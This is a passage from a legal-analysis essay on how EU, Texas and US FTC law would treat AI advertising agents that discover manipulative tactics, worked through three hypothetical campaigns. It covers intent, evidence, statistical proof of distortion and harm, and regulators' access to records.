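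Persistence is a weak sign of manipulation. In fifty trials in which Gervais and Nay confronted AI agents with one failure after another, the agents never drifted from their assigned goals. That shows a stable aim, but an honest campaign agent would also keep trying to sell jackets. Opacity is an even weaker sign, since being unable to explain why an agent chose an audience is not evidence that it was looking for distressed people. Opacity is a better reason to shift the burden of proof. Gervais and Nay make a similar suggestion, that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system but cannot explain what it did.

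In practice, the two proposals differ less than the debate between them suggests. Both hold people and companies responsible, and Ayres and Balkin are willing to presume that programs have intentions, even though they do not think programs have them. A court applying the AI Act could mostly ignore the debate, because the Act accepts an effect in place of an objective. The debate matters more under a law that expressly requires intent.

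### Texas requires intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025). According to WilmerHale's *Texas Enacts New AI Law* (2025), almost all of the Act's prohibitions require intent.

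None of the three campaigns is likely to violate the manipulation ban. Taking out an expensive loan or buying a jacket is neither self-harm nor a crime. The capsule ad comes closest, because some readers may stop taking their medicine. A court would have to classify stopping medicine as physical self-harm and find that somebody intended to encourage it, but the seller wanted subscriptions and had not read the ad.

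The bill as introduced, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, was more relevant to advertising than the enacted law. It also provided that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", a clause the enacted law omits. The clause would have given the theoretical debate practical consequences, because it applied only if the software itself acted intentionally. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the capsule agent intended people to believe its claim, because that was the foreseeable result. But a court that required human thoughts for intent might have concluded that no AI system could break the rule.

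The enacted Texas law defines an AI system much as the EU does, including systems that pursue an "implicit objective". The definition therefore covers software that pursues goals nobody spelled out, but the law's manipulation ban most naturally refers to the intentions of the person who develops or deploys the system. Its discrimination rule also requires intent. If the lender's choice of postcodes concentrated its ads on a racial minority, that disparity alone would not prove an intent to discriminate.

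This approach helps businesses because they know fairly precisely what to avoid and are not penalised for honest mistakes. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) describes a combination of prohibitions on a few intentional harms and wider powers to investigate. But a ban on intentional manipulation misses most of what can go wrong with an ad optimiser, which typically fails by finding a harmful tactic that nobody requested. Other laws may still apply, including ordinary US rules on deceptive advertising, under which an advertiser's motive is generally irrelevant.

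### What would show that people knew

Evidence of what people knew is useful even where a law does not require intent. Under the AI Act, it can show that a company could have foreseen the harm, and undermines a claim that the manipulation was incidental. It can also determine whether biased targeting of poorer people counts as exploitation, as discussed in the previous section.

Knowledge can also help to prove intent. Ayres and Balkin cite an established American rule for intentional torts, which treats someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain as having desired it. A lender that made loans knowing most of its borrowers would be unable to repay might therefore intend that outcome in the legal sense, even if it would have preferred to be repaid. It is uncertain whether a Texas court would read "intentionally aims" that broadly.

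Prompts are the most direct evidence of intent. Ayres and Balkin would treat a prompt designed to produce defamatory material about a public figure as proof of "actual malice", the state of mind US defamation law requires in such cases. By analogy, an advertiser that tells its agent to "make people afraid of running out of time" would find it hard to call the resulting countdown an accident. The capsule seller's prompt is much less incriminating. Its line about following the rules suggests good faith, though it also shows that somebody realised the agent might break them.

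Goal settings are weaker evidence of what a company wanted, but they can show what it chose to ignore. The lender gave its agent a goal that counted funded loans but not repayments. That could be an oversight, but it would look deliberate if an engineer had proposed counting only loans that borrowers repaid without taking out another, and a manager had refused because volume would fall.

Dashboards show what people could easily have learned. The lender's manager, who reads only the weekly report, may not know who the borrowers are. But the agent must have records of postcodes and times of day to move the budget between them, and the lender's accounts show who took out a second loan to repay the first. A regulator should ask for both the report the manager read and the data it left out. For the clothing shop, the key record may be the setup page where the owner let the assistant apply its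 own suggestions. It proves that the owner delegated the decision, but not that the owner knew about the countdown.

Ignored warnings are often better evidence than any of these because they have dates. Suppose a pharmacist writes to the capsule seller on 3 March to complain that a customer has stopped taking blood-pressure tablets, and the ad is still running on 3 April. The seller can't claim ignorance after receiving the complaint. Refund requests, rejected ads and alerts from the vendor can also show when the seller was warned. Meta's internal documents on scam ads, described earlier, suggest how revealing company records can be.

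Regulators need powers to obtain such records. After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand high-level descriptions of an AI system's purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring, along with its performance metrics and known limitations. The original Texas bill also listed marketing materials and terms of use as evidence of a system's primary purpose, though only in its section on sexual content. Marketing would often be useful evidence for ad software too. For example, a promise to "find customers at their moment of need" shows that the vendor has at least considered when people are easiest to persuade.

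A test that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason to avoid learning about their systems' effects. The less the lender's manager learns about the borrowers, the easier it is to deny intent. The EU's test reduces this incentive because a company is also responsible for effects it should have foreseen. Texas instead protects a company from liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing or feedback from others.

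## How could distortion and harm be proved?

Under the EU bans, a regulator can prove a manipulative effect instead of intent, so a case against an ad optimiser depends mainly on what its ads did to people. The regulator must show that the campaign distorted behaviour, or was likely to, and that significant harm was a reasonably likely result. The hypothetical clothing shop's own sales tests are good evidence of distortion, but each buyer loses very little. The lender's borrowers can lose a lot, but they needed money anyway, so it is harder to show that the ads changed their behaviour.

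### The legal standard

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a technique materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The wording comes almost unchanged from the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*. An impairment is appreciable if it is substantial. To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour.

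A sensible test for distortion is whether the technique left people less able to decide than they would otherwise have been. The false countdown does this by giving shoppers a wrong idea of what happens if they wait. A person's not knowing how software may be affecting them isn't enough to count as distortion, because hardly anyone who sees an online ad understands this, and nearly every ad would qualify.

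The ban on exploiting vulnerability requires proof of a substantial effect on behaviour but not of an impaired decision, because in the Commission's view vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions and protect themselves.

Under either ban, a regulator can prove distortion by showing that the practice is likely to change behaviour, without finding a person whose behaviour changed. The Commission treats "likely" as meaning "capable". Evidence can include scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. Authorities should normally consider an average member of the group the system targets. For an ad aimed at people over 75, that presumably means an average person over 75.

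The average person is a poor guide when software writes a different message for every reader. In such cases, the Commission lets authorities examine the effect on specific individuals. Consumer law supports this approach. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a telecoms company had given one subscriber wrong information that cost the subscriber money. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one customer. An agent therefore isn't exempt from the rules just because it sends each person a different false message.

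The evidence is harder to obtain, though, when the system writes a separate message for each reader. A statistical test needs many people who saw the same message, and a message written for one reader has no comparison group. The regulator would have to rely on what the message said, or test how the system writes to many similar readers.

### Three consumer cases

No court has yet applied these terms to a manipulative AI system, so the Commission draws on consumer law rulings. Those rulings should stay relevant because the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed replacement for the directive, keeps the directive's rules on misleading and aggressive practices.

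In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the CJEU held that false information makes an ad misleading only if it is also likely to cause the consumer to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An Italian supermarket promotion in 2008 had advertised a laptop at a reduced price, but a customer who went to the shop in Trento found that it was not available. Italy's competition authority fined the companies involved, and they appealed. The Italian court was unsure whether false information was enough on its own, partly because the Italian version of the directive differed from the English and French.

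However, the CJEU defined such decisions broadly enough to include entering the shop. By analogy, clicking on an ad should count too. That makes distortion easier to prove for an ad optimiser than for a supermarket leaflet, because the software records clicks and purchases for each version of an ad. The capsule seller's agent, for example, has sales figures for both its medical claims and its milder ads.

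In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), the CJEU considered ads for television subscriptions that prominently displayed a low monthly price but omitted a further six-monthly charge or made it less conspicuous. According to a digest of the ruling, IPPT's *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* (2016), splitting a price and highlighting one part is misleading if it is likely to give a false impression of a good price and change people's decisions. A company can break this rule even if its offer contains all the information the law requires. A short television slot does not excuse a misleading presentation, although courts may consider the limits of the medium when judging omissions.

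The lender's ad, with its interest rate in the small print, resembles the Danish ads. The lender would struggle to argue that a phone screen is too small to show the interest rate prominently, since the same screen has room for a promise of money in ten minutes.

The CJEU's *Compass Banca* (2024) is the most recent case and the most relevant to software that exploits mental shortcuts. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered loan customers an insurance policy covering risks unrelated to the loan. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, explain that customers could refuse the policy, but the competition authority argued that people widely saw the loan and the policy as a single offer. It attributed this to "framing", meaning that the way a choice is presented influences the decision. In 2019 it fined the bank 4.7 million euros. It had also wanted the bank to leave seven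 days between the two contracts. In assessing the violation's seriousness, the authority stressed that loan applicants typically need money quickly.

An Italian court asked the CJEU whether the average consumer in EU law is perfectly rational. The CJEU answered that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But the risk of a bias is not enough, and a court or authority must have "duly established" that the practice distorts behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high, and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

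The ruling can be reconciled with the Commission's view that a technique only has to be capable of distorting behaviour, if "capable" describes what a regulator must prove and "duly established" describes the standard of proof. The regulator does not have to show that anyone was actually affected, but it needs evidence about the specific countdown on the specific page. General research on why people dislike missing bargains would not be enough. A seller that tests everything on its pages has probably produced that evidence itself.

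### How many people did the countdown move?

The clothing shop's assistant kept the countdown after sales rose from two to three per thousand showings of the ad. That result probably exaggerates the effect, because an optimiser tries many changes and keeps those with the best early results, some of which are partly luck. Suppose a larger test finds that 2.4% of product-page visitors who see the countdown buy the jacket, compared with 2.0% of those who don't.

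This is a lift test applied to one feature of a page. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the average purchase rate and $d$ is the difference to detect. With $p = 0.022$ and $d = 0.004$, the test needs about 21,500 people per group. The factor of 16 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. A small shop might wait months for 43,000 visitors, whereas a large platform could get them in an afternoon.

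Even then, the size of the effect remains uncertain. In a test this large, about 516 people would buy with the countdown and 430 without it. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.28 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 0.12 to 0.68 points, or between 1,200 and 6,800 extra sales per million visitors.

If the measured difference of 0.4 percentage points is right, the countdown adds 4,000 sales per million visitors to the 20,000 that would have happened anyway. The table divides visitors by what they would do with and without the countdown, under two assumptions that fit the sales figures equally well.

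| Visitors, per million | If the countdown deters nobody | If it deters 1,000 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Buy either way | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Buy only because of the countdown | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Would have bought, but the countdown puts them off | 0 | 1,000 |
| Buy in neither case | 976,000 | 975,000 |
| Total sales with the countdown | 24,000 | 24,000 |

The net gain in sales is the minimum number of people the countdown caused to buy, provided the test runs long enough to exclude those who would have bought the same jacket a week later. Here that is one buyer in six if the countdown deterred nobody, and more if it irritated some people into leaving.

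Nobody can tell which buyers bought because of the countdown, since nobody can observe the same visit both with and without it. A buyer who sued for compensation would struggle to prove causation, because the chance that the countdown caused any particular purchase is only about 17%. A regulator doesn't need to identify the affected buyers, because the ban requires only a likely effect.

The shop could argue more convincingly that the average visitor seems unaffected, because the countdown changed the behaviour of only 0.4% of visitors. In support, it could cite *Compass Banca*, in which the CJEU distinguished the average consumer from a "very credulous or naïve" one.

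But most visitors would not have bought a jacket with or without a countdown. It would be odd if a shop could make a deceptive page more lawful by attracting more people with no interest in its products. The Commission also says that the average-consumer test is not statistical, so no fixed percentage of people has to fall for a practice. A typical shopper will probably believe a timer on a shop's page, and that belief matters to anyone who is undecided. On that view, the lift confirms that the false belief affects decisions, and the percentage is small mainly because few visitors were close to buying.

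### Higher sales do not prove an impaired choice

A rise in purchases from 2.0% to 2.4% shows that a change to the page affected behaviour, but not whether the change informed people or misled them. A better photograph or a free pair of gloves might also produce that rise. A countdown to the end of a real sale might too, and it would help people decide by telling them something true.

When an ad makes a false claim, its content provides much of the remaining proof. The countdown is untrue and concerns the price, so a court could readily infer that the extra buyers decided on false information. Comparing it with a timer that carries a notice that the price will not change, as in the previous section, would strengthen the inference. A court could not draw the same inference about the lender, whose ads are true. Its agent's low cost per loan shows only that distressed people borrow more often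 when they see the ad, as one would also expect if they understood the terms perfectly and needed the money.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured impairment more directly in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered American consumers a dubious data protection service. With a neutral choice, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or pressure users, raised this to 25.8%, and aggressive ones, which made refusing tedious, to 41.9%. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version. When dark patterns were present, people hardly reacted to the price, which is a sign of impairment because people weighing up an offer normally care what it costs.

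A second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual designs. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked especially well, but messages urging people to act now did not increase purchases. A regulator therefore can't assume from published research that a countdown works, and a shop could cite this result in its defence. The shop's own test should carry more weight because it measured the effect of this countdown on this jacket.

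Another method is to record what people want before showing them the manipulative design. In a 2022 study for the European Commission by Francisco Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues, the share of choices that contradicted people's stated preferences rose to about 47% among average consumers and 51% among vulnerable ones when they faced dark patterns. This measure is closer to the legal idea of impairment than a sales figure is, although people's preferences in a survey may differ from those in a shop.

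Regret is easier to measure in a real shop. Suppose the clothing shop writes to recent buyers, tells them that the jacket still costs 60 euros and will for the rest of the month, and lets them cancel for free. If 5% of those who bought from the plain page cancel, compared with 15% of those who saw the countdown, the ten-point difference suggests that many of the extra buyers did not really want the jacket. By the same rule of thumb, detecting such a difference takes only about 144 buyers in each group, which requires fewer than 14,000 visitors in total, compared with 43,000 for the sales test.

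Some of those people might cancel because they resent the lie, even if they like the jacket. The opposite error is also possible, because people tend to justify what they have already bought. That may be why readers steered by a chatbot in the e-book experiment seemed as content with their books as other readers were.

### When is harm significant?

The AI Act does not define significant harm. The Commission says it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that these harms often occur together. It lists five considerations for judging whether harm is significant, based partly on two CJEU rulings about protected natural sites, one involving cockle fishing and the other a road. The table applies these considerations to the invented campaigns.

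| Consideration | Jacket | Capsule | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | At most 60 euros, less whatever the jacket is worth to the buyer | A possible stroke if someone stops taking medicine | Debt that the borrower cannot repay |
| Context and cumulative effects | Slight, unless the buyer meets many such countdowns | The cost of the subscription comes on top of the risk to health | New borrowing adds to existing arrears |
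| Scale and intensity | About 4,000 extra sales per million visitors | Depends on how many subscribers stop treatment | Depends on how many borrowers default or borrow again |
| Vulnerability | The countdown appears to everyone | Many buyers are probably old | The agent selects people in distress |
| Duration and reversibility | The buyer can usually return the jacket within 14 days | Damage from a stroke may be permanent | Debt can last for months or years |

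The capsule and the loan could both cause significant harm. Suppose the lender charges 100 euros a month on its 500-euro loan and a borrower repays each loan with a new one. After six months, the borrower has paid 600 euros in charges and still owes 500. The Commission gives the example of a system that exploits the financial vulnerability of poor people and creates a "downward spiral" of hardship. It also says that a risk acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for vulnerable groups, and recommends a precautionary approach where the harm is uncertain.

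Whether the jacket countdown causes significant harm is a close question. The countdown makes people spend an extra 240,000 euros per million visitors, but each extra buyer spends only 60 euros and gets a jacket in return. If the jacket is worth 45 euros to the average extra buyer, the loss is 15 euros each and 60,000 euros in total. The Commission counts the number of people affected as relevant to significance, but also says that the individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case".

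These statements are compatible if scale can make a significant individual harm worse but can't make a trivial one significant. That is the most natural reading of "always" and "in each case". On this reading, Article 5 doesn't prohibit the jacket campaign, whether it reaches a thousand people or a hundred million. US law differs because the FTC can add up small injuries to many people.

There is also a case for counting the shoppers' losses together. The Act's ban on manipulation refers to harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission wants authorities to consider "systemic, indirect adverse impacts". A group that loses 60,000 euros has lost a significant amount. The rulings on natural sites offer weaker support for this argument. Many small losses can add up to serious damage to a protected site because the site suffers them all itself, whereas each of the 4,000 shoppers loses only a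 little.

Repeated harm to the same people is a more promising argument for a regulator. The clothing shop's assistant comes from an advertising platform, which might supply it to 10,000 other shops. If the assistant starts using false countdowns in many of them because they increase sales, some people may make an unwanted 60-euro purchase every month. That adds up to 720 euros a year, which could be significant for someone on a low income. No single shop causes this much harm, but the platform is the provider of the assistant in all of them. A regulator could therefore have a case against the platform without having one against any shop, though it would need to follow the same shoppers across many sites to prove the harm.

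Otherwise, the jacket purchase falls under consumer law. *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* (Pappalardo, 2025) concludes that the directive applies and Article 5 does not if the only consequence is a purchase the consumer would not otherwise have made.

### Connecting the harm to the campaign

A regulator must also connect the distorted behaviour to harm that has happened or is reasonably likely. It matters whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and took precautions. The Commission recommends providing user controls and clear information about the system, complying with other laws, and following industry standards for safe design.

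The capsule example shows why likelihood matters. Suppose 1,000 people stop taking blood-pressure tablets after seeing the ad, and their chance of a stroke within a year rises from 1% to 1.5%. The expected number of strokes would rise from 10 to 15. No doctor could say which five the ad caused, and with numbers this small, chance could hide the increase. If the law required a proven victim, the seller might never be liable. Under the AI Act, it should be enough to show that the ad encourages people to replace their tablets and to provide a cardiologist's evidence that stopping them is dangerous. A seller of blood-pressure remedies would also struggle to argue that this risk was unforeseeable.

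The lender can object that its borrowers would have borrowed anyway. Suppose that 40 in 10,000 people in arrears take out its loan after seeing the ad, compared with 10 in 10,000 similar people who haven't seen it. A lift test would attribute 30 loans to the ad. But 20 of those 30 borrowers might otherwise have gone to another lender at the same price, so only 10 took on a debt they would have avoided. The ad still influenced where the 20 borrowed, and the CJEU counts decisions on whether, how and on what terms to buy, but it may have done them little additional harm. A regulator couldn't separate these groups using the lender's own records, and would need a credit register or a survey of people who didn't see the ad.

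The lender could also object that people default because they lose their jobs or fall ill. The Commission excludes harm from external factors that the company could not reasonably foresee and control. That protects a lender whose customer becomes ill after taking out an affordable loan. It is a weak defence for this lender, whose agent chose people because they had been reading about rent arrears. They were in financial trouble before the loan, and the agent used that to target them.

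The Commission adds that a system's opacity or transparency "may affect the conclusion" about causation, but does not say in whose favour. A company could argue that nobody can trace a harm to an opaque system. It would be more sensible for a court to hold missing explanations against the company that chose the system, as Gervais and Nay suggest for questions of intent. Otherwise a vendor could weaken the case against it by keeping fewer records.

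### Which records exist, and who can obtain them?

An ad optimiser has to measure its results to work, so somebody usually holds better evidence than a regulator could collect from scratch. The most valuable records are the test logs, which show which versions of an ad ran, who saw them and how many people bought. For a campaign agent, the records may also include the instructions it received and the steps it took.

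Rejected ads are useful evidence because a regulator can compare them with successful ones. The capsule agent's discarded ads about a healthy routine, for example, can serve as a control group for its medical claims. If the mild ad sold 10 subscriptions per 10,000 showings and the medical ad sold 30 to the same audience, a regulator can estimate the effect of the claim without running an experiment. But the audiences must be comparable, and an optimiser increasingly shows successful ads to the people most likely to respond, so later sales figures combine the effects of wording and audience. The best evidence therefore comes from early tests, before the agent starts moving the budget, unless the software assigned people to versions at random throughout.

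The platform, the vendor and the advertiser each hold some of these records. Authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand relevant documents and data under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, and consumer authorities also have investigative powers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also lets authorities require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims, so the capsule seller might have to show that its capsule works. But these powers are of little use if the data no longer exists. Since the AI Act does not require detailed logs for most ad agents, a vendor might lawfully delete a failed variant after a week.

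Someone also has to suspect manipulation before they can ask for evidence of it. Zardiashvili points out that enforcement of the directive relies on consumer complaints, which works less well when the manipulation is hidden. The lender's customers, for example, may blame only themselves and never complain.

Researchers and journalists can look for evidence in public ad archives. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish the ads they show and keep them available for a year after they last run. Each entry includes the ad, the advertiser, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. Approved researchers can also request unpublished data from these companies to study risks to the EU as a whole.

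The archives would help with the capsule, because the false claim is in the ad. They would miss the countdown, which is on the shop's own page. An investigator could expose that deception by opening the page in two browsers and seeing the timer restart, but would need the shop's data to learn its effect. The archives are least useful against the lender. They contain the ad, which is true, and the targeting criteria the advertiser selected, which may be only "adults in France". If the delivery software found the people in arrears by itself, no entry would describe them.

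Most other outside audits fail when ads are short-lived and personalised. Ali and colleagues recorded the ads that 132 Facebook users saw. If a similar panel were drawn from an audience of a million people, and one ad reached 50,000 of them, an average of six or seven panel members would see it, enough to notice a pattern. If an agent instead wrote 1,000 different ads and showed each to 50 people, the panel would still record six or seven ads on average, but they would almost certainly all be different, and the chance of catching any particular ad would be less than 1%. An auditor could check those few ads for false claims but could not compare how different people responded to the same one.

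Fake accounts, a common alternative, work poorly here because the agent may show its worst ads only to people with a history of money trouble, and an auditor would have to guess which history to imitate. The archive might eventually contain all 1,000 ads, but it would not link them to individual readers or their purchases.

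## Would the FTC's unfairness test catch the same conduct?

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI, so the Federal Trade Commission relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which applies whatever technology a company uses. The FTC doesn't have to show that an ad optimiser is an AI system, that it used a particular technique or that its audience belonged to a listed group. It can also add up small losses to many people, which gives it a better case against the clothing shop's countdown than an EU regulator has under Article 5. A case against the lender is harder to make, because its ads are true and American consumer law mostly lets adults accept bad deals.

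### The three parts of the test

Under the unfairness test that Congress wrote into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC (1980) had already set out this test in a letter to two senators. That letter, now called the Unfairness Statement, is still the best guide to what each part of the test means.

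Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional distress does not ordinarily count. A practice can also cause substantial injury by doing "a small harm to a large number of people". J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gives the example of Orkin, a pest control company that had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life. In 1980 it raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year, but Orkin took in more than 7.5 million dollars, and the FTC found the practice unfair.

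A small chance of serious harm can also count as substantial injury. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray hot fuel, and kept quiet about the danger. The accident rate was below 0.001%. The FTC decided that the silence was unfair, though not deceptive, because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and owners had no other way to learn of the risk. By the same logic, a few strokes among the capsule seller's customers could be a substantial injury.

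The FTC counts lower prices and convenience as benefits, and it also considers the cost of any remedy. A false countdown has almost no benefit to offset its harm. The lender has a better argument, because some of its customers presumably needed 500 dollars to repair a car and repaid the loan on time.

The avoidance requirement limits the FTC most. The agency expects people to compare offers and protect themselves, and it acts when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice. The phrase "takes advantage of" helps the case against the lender, whose agent found its borrowers' distress but did not create it. The FTC also accepts that people could in theory avoid almost any harm, for example by hiring an expert to test each product, but it does not expect them to go that far.

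None of the unfairness test's three parts requires intent. The FTC also does not have to prove separately that a technique impaired anyone's decision. It must still connect the practice to the injury, and a company's own sales tests can help establish that connection.

### Why the FTC uses the test cautiously

The FTC adopted this test after a looser one nearly ruined the agency. From 1964 the FTC considered whether a practice offended public policy, was immoral or unscrupulous, or injured consumers. In 1972 the Supreme Court mentioned these criteria with apparent approval, and the FTC began to treat any one of them as enough to make a practice unfair.

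In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to children, with options ranging from a ban on all ads aimed at the youngest viewers to limits on ads for sugary food. The *Washington Post* complained that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) reuses the phrase for the FTC's latest proposal on AI. According to Beales, Congress withheld the FTC's funding and shut it down for several days. Congress also stopped the agency from using unfairness in new rules on advertising, and did not reauthorise it for 14 years.

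Some of the restrictions from that period remain. Under the statute, as published in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the FTC still may not issue a rule in the children's advertising proceeding, or in any "substantially similar proceeding", on the ground that the advertising is unfair. If campaign agents throughout the industry learned that children were the easiest people to persuade, the FTC could sue the agents' owners individually, but it could not use unfairness to justify a general rule like the one it proposed in 1978.

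Before proposing a new rule on unfair or deceptive practices, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". This requirement works well for a tactic that thousands of shops copy from each other, but poorly for agents that each discover a different tactic and drop it two weeks later.

The 1994 amendment also prevents the FTC from using public policy as the main basis for calling a practice unfair. The FTC must show that the lender's practice injured poor people, not just argue that taking advantage of them is wrong.

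Beales thinks the agency learned the right lesson. He argues that it should protect people's ability to choose and leave their choices alone, and that an unwise purchase is a reason for consumer education rather than law enforcement. In *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), the law professor Luke Herrine replies that this approach relies on too simple a model of markets, in which well-informed shoppers discipline sellers. He describes how regulators moved away from it after the financial crisis, and especially under President Biden, to stop companies from exploiting people's lack of power or good alternatives. The statute's wording did not change, so a court could accept either approach, and whether the lender is liable may depend on which one the court prefers.

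### Four cases about design

*FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision, is the most useful precedent against companies that blame somebody else for the harm. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could create cheques and email them. It did little to verify that users owned the bank accounts they named, and fraudsters drew cheques on strangers' accounts. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the losses. The court held that Neovi had caused them too, because it created and delivered the cheques and had reason to know that many were fraudulent. Neovi was liable even though it had deceived nobody and had not wanted the fraud. An advertiser whose agent writes and delivers harmful ads would struggle to argue that it was further removed from the harm than Neovi was.

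In 2016 a federal court found that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps, often without a password. Amazon argued that parents could have prevented the charges or asked for refunds. The judge thought it unreasonable to expect people to anticipate charges in apps labelled "free", and counted the time they spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. A court would probably respond similarly if the clothing shop argued that customers can always send the jacket back.

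In its case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, the FTC said the design of the game's buttons let players buy items by accident while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview something. More than a million users had complained, and Epic had used internal tests to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find. Epic agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. Epic's internal tests resemble those an ad optimiser runs continuously, except that people at Epic chose which results to act on.

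The Amazon Prime case was the largest of these. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of using confusing pages to enrol shoppers in the subscription without their consent, and of making them click six times across four pages to cancel. It also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected clearer designs because these hurt revenue. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had violated a separate law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, so the settlement is little evidence of how a court would have applied the unfairness test.

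All four cases involved people who lost money they had not knowingly agreed to spend. The jacket buyers, the capsule subscribers and the lender's borrowers, however, all deliberately clicked "buy" or "accept". The four cases make it easier to hold a company responsible for its software, but they don't establish that persuading someone to agree can itself be unfair.

### Deception is usually the easier route

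Section 5 also prohibits deception, which the FTC can prove with less evidence than unfairness. The agency must show a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, about something likely to affect their decisions. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. An ad aimed at people with high blood pressure can therefore be deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable person with that condition, even if a pharmacist would see through it.

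The FTC does not weigh benefits in a deception case. Beales calls this a shortcut, because a false claim that matters to buyers almost never has benefits worth counting. Motive is also irrelevant. Sayyed (2026) calls that principle "well settled" in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, which criticises the FTC on many other points. A false ad is therefore deceptive whether a person or an optimisation loop produced it, and the FTC does not need to decide whether software can be "purposefully" manipulative.

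The capsule seller would almost certainly lose. American advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, and health claims generally require sound scientific evidence. The FTC would only have to prove that the seller lacked adequate evidence that the capsule lowers blood pressure, not that the capsule fails to lower it.

The countdown is nearly as easy a case. It falsely tells shoppers that a price is about to rise. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, so it would not need the large sales test described in the previous section. A 2022 FTC staff report lists baseless countdown timers among common dark patterns.

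The FTC could make much the same argument against the lender about small print as an EU regulator could, since fine print does not cure a misleading headline under US law either. But this argument would fail if the lender moved the rate to the top of the ad, even though the agent would still be targeting people in arrears.

| Campaign | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | Strong, because the deadline is false and concerns the price | Fairly strong, because many buyers lose a little and the false deadline benefits no shopper |
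| Capsule | Very strong, because the seller has no evidence for a medical claim | Strong, because some buyers risk serious illness and can't easily test the claim |
| Loan | Depends on how prominently the ad shows the interest rate | Depends mainly on whether borrowers could reasonably avoid the debt |

In *Deception by Design* (2020), the law professor Lauren Willis argues that optimised marketing undermines the usual ways of proving deception. A judge may read an ad and find it clear, but software can find the people who misunderstand it. The FTC may show the ad to a sample of consumers, but that sample will not resemble the audience the software selected, and there may be thousands of versions to test. The FTC may also look for evidence that marketers meant to mislead, since people who try to deceive often succeed, but there may be no such evidence when software optimises the ad. Willis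 would look at what a company's actual customers understood, and would make companies responsible for designing fair marketing.

Her approach would help most in the lender's case. An investigator could ask 300 recent borrowers what they expected to pay in total. If most answered far below the true cost, that would be better evidence than a professor's opinion of the small print. But companies could be held responsible for confusion they did not cause, since many people misunderstand loans however carefully a lender explains them. The investigator could allow for this by showing a similar group plainly worded loan terms and counting only the difference in confusion between the two groups.

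### Can people avoid an influence they cannot see?

American courts have said that consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it, or if they know how to undo it. A borrower who sees the lender's ad at eleven at night, two days before payday, knows that she is short of money, but not that software picked her out for that reason.

The lender would say that this makes no difference, because the injury is a debt she can't repay and she can avoid it by not borrowing. Someone who walks past a pawnshop doesn't know why its owner chose that street either. If the terms are clear, the FTC would probably defer to her decision under Beales's version of the test.

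Not knowing about the targeting makes an ad harder to resist only if knowing would help, which is doubtful. In the e-book experiment described earlier, a label and a warning made little difference to what people chose. A notice that reads "you are seeing this because you seem to be behind on your rent" might annoy the borrower without changing what she does.

A better reply is that the targeting hides information about her risk. Suppose 20% of people who take out such loans end up repaying one loan with another for months, but 60% of those the agent selects do. A careful borrower who looks up the general figure will underestimate her risk by a factor of three. She has no way to get the right figure, which is in the lender's own accounts. This resembles the tractor case, in which the manufacturer knew about a danger that owners could not discover.

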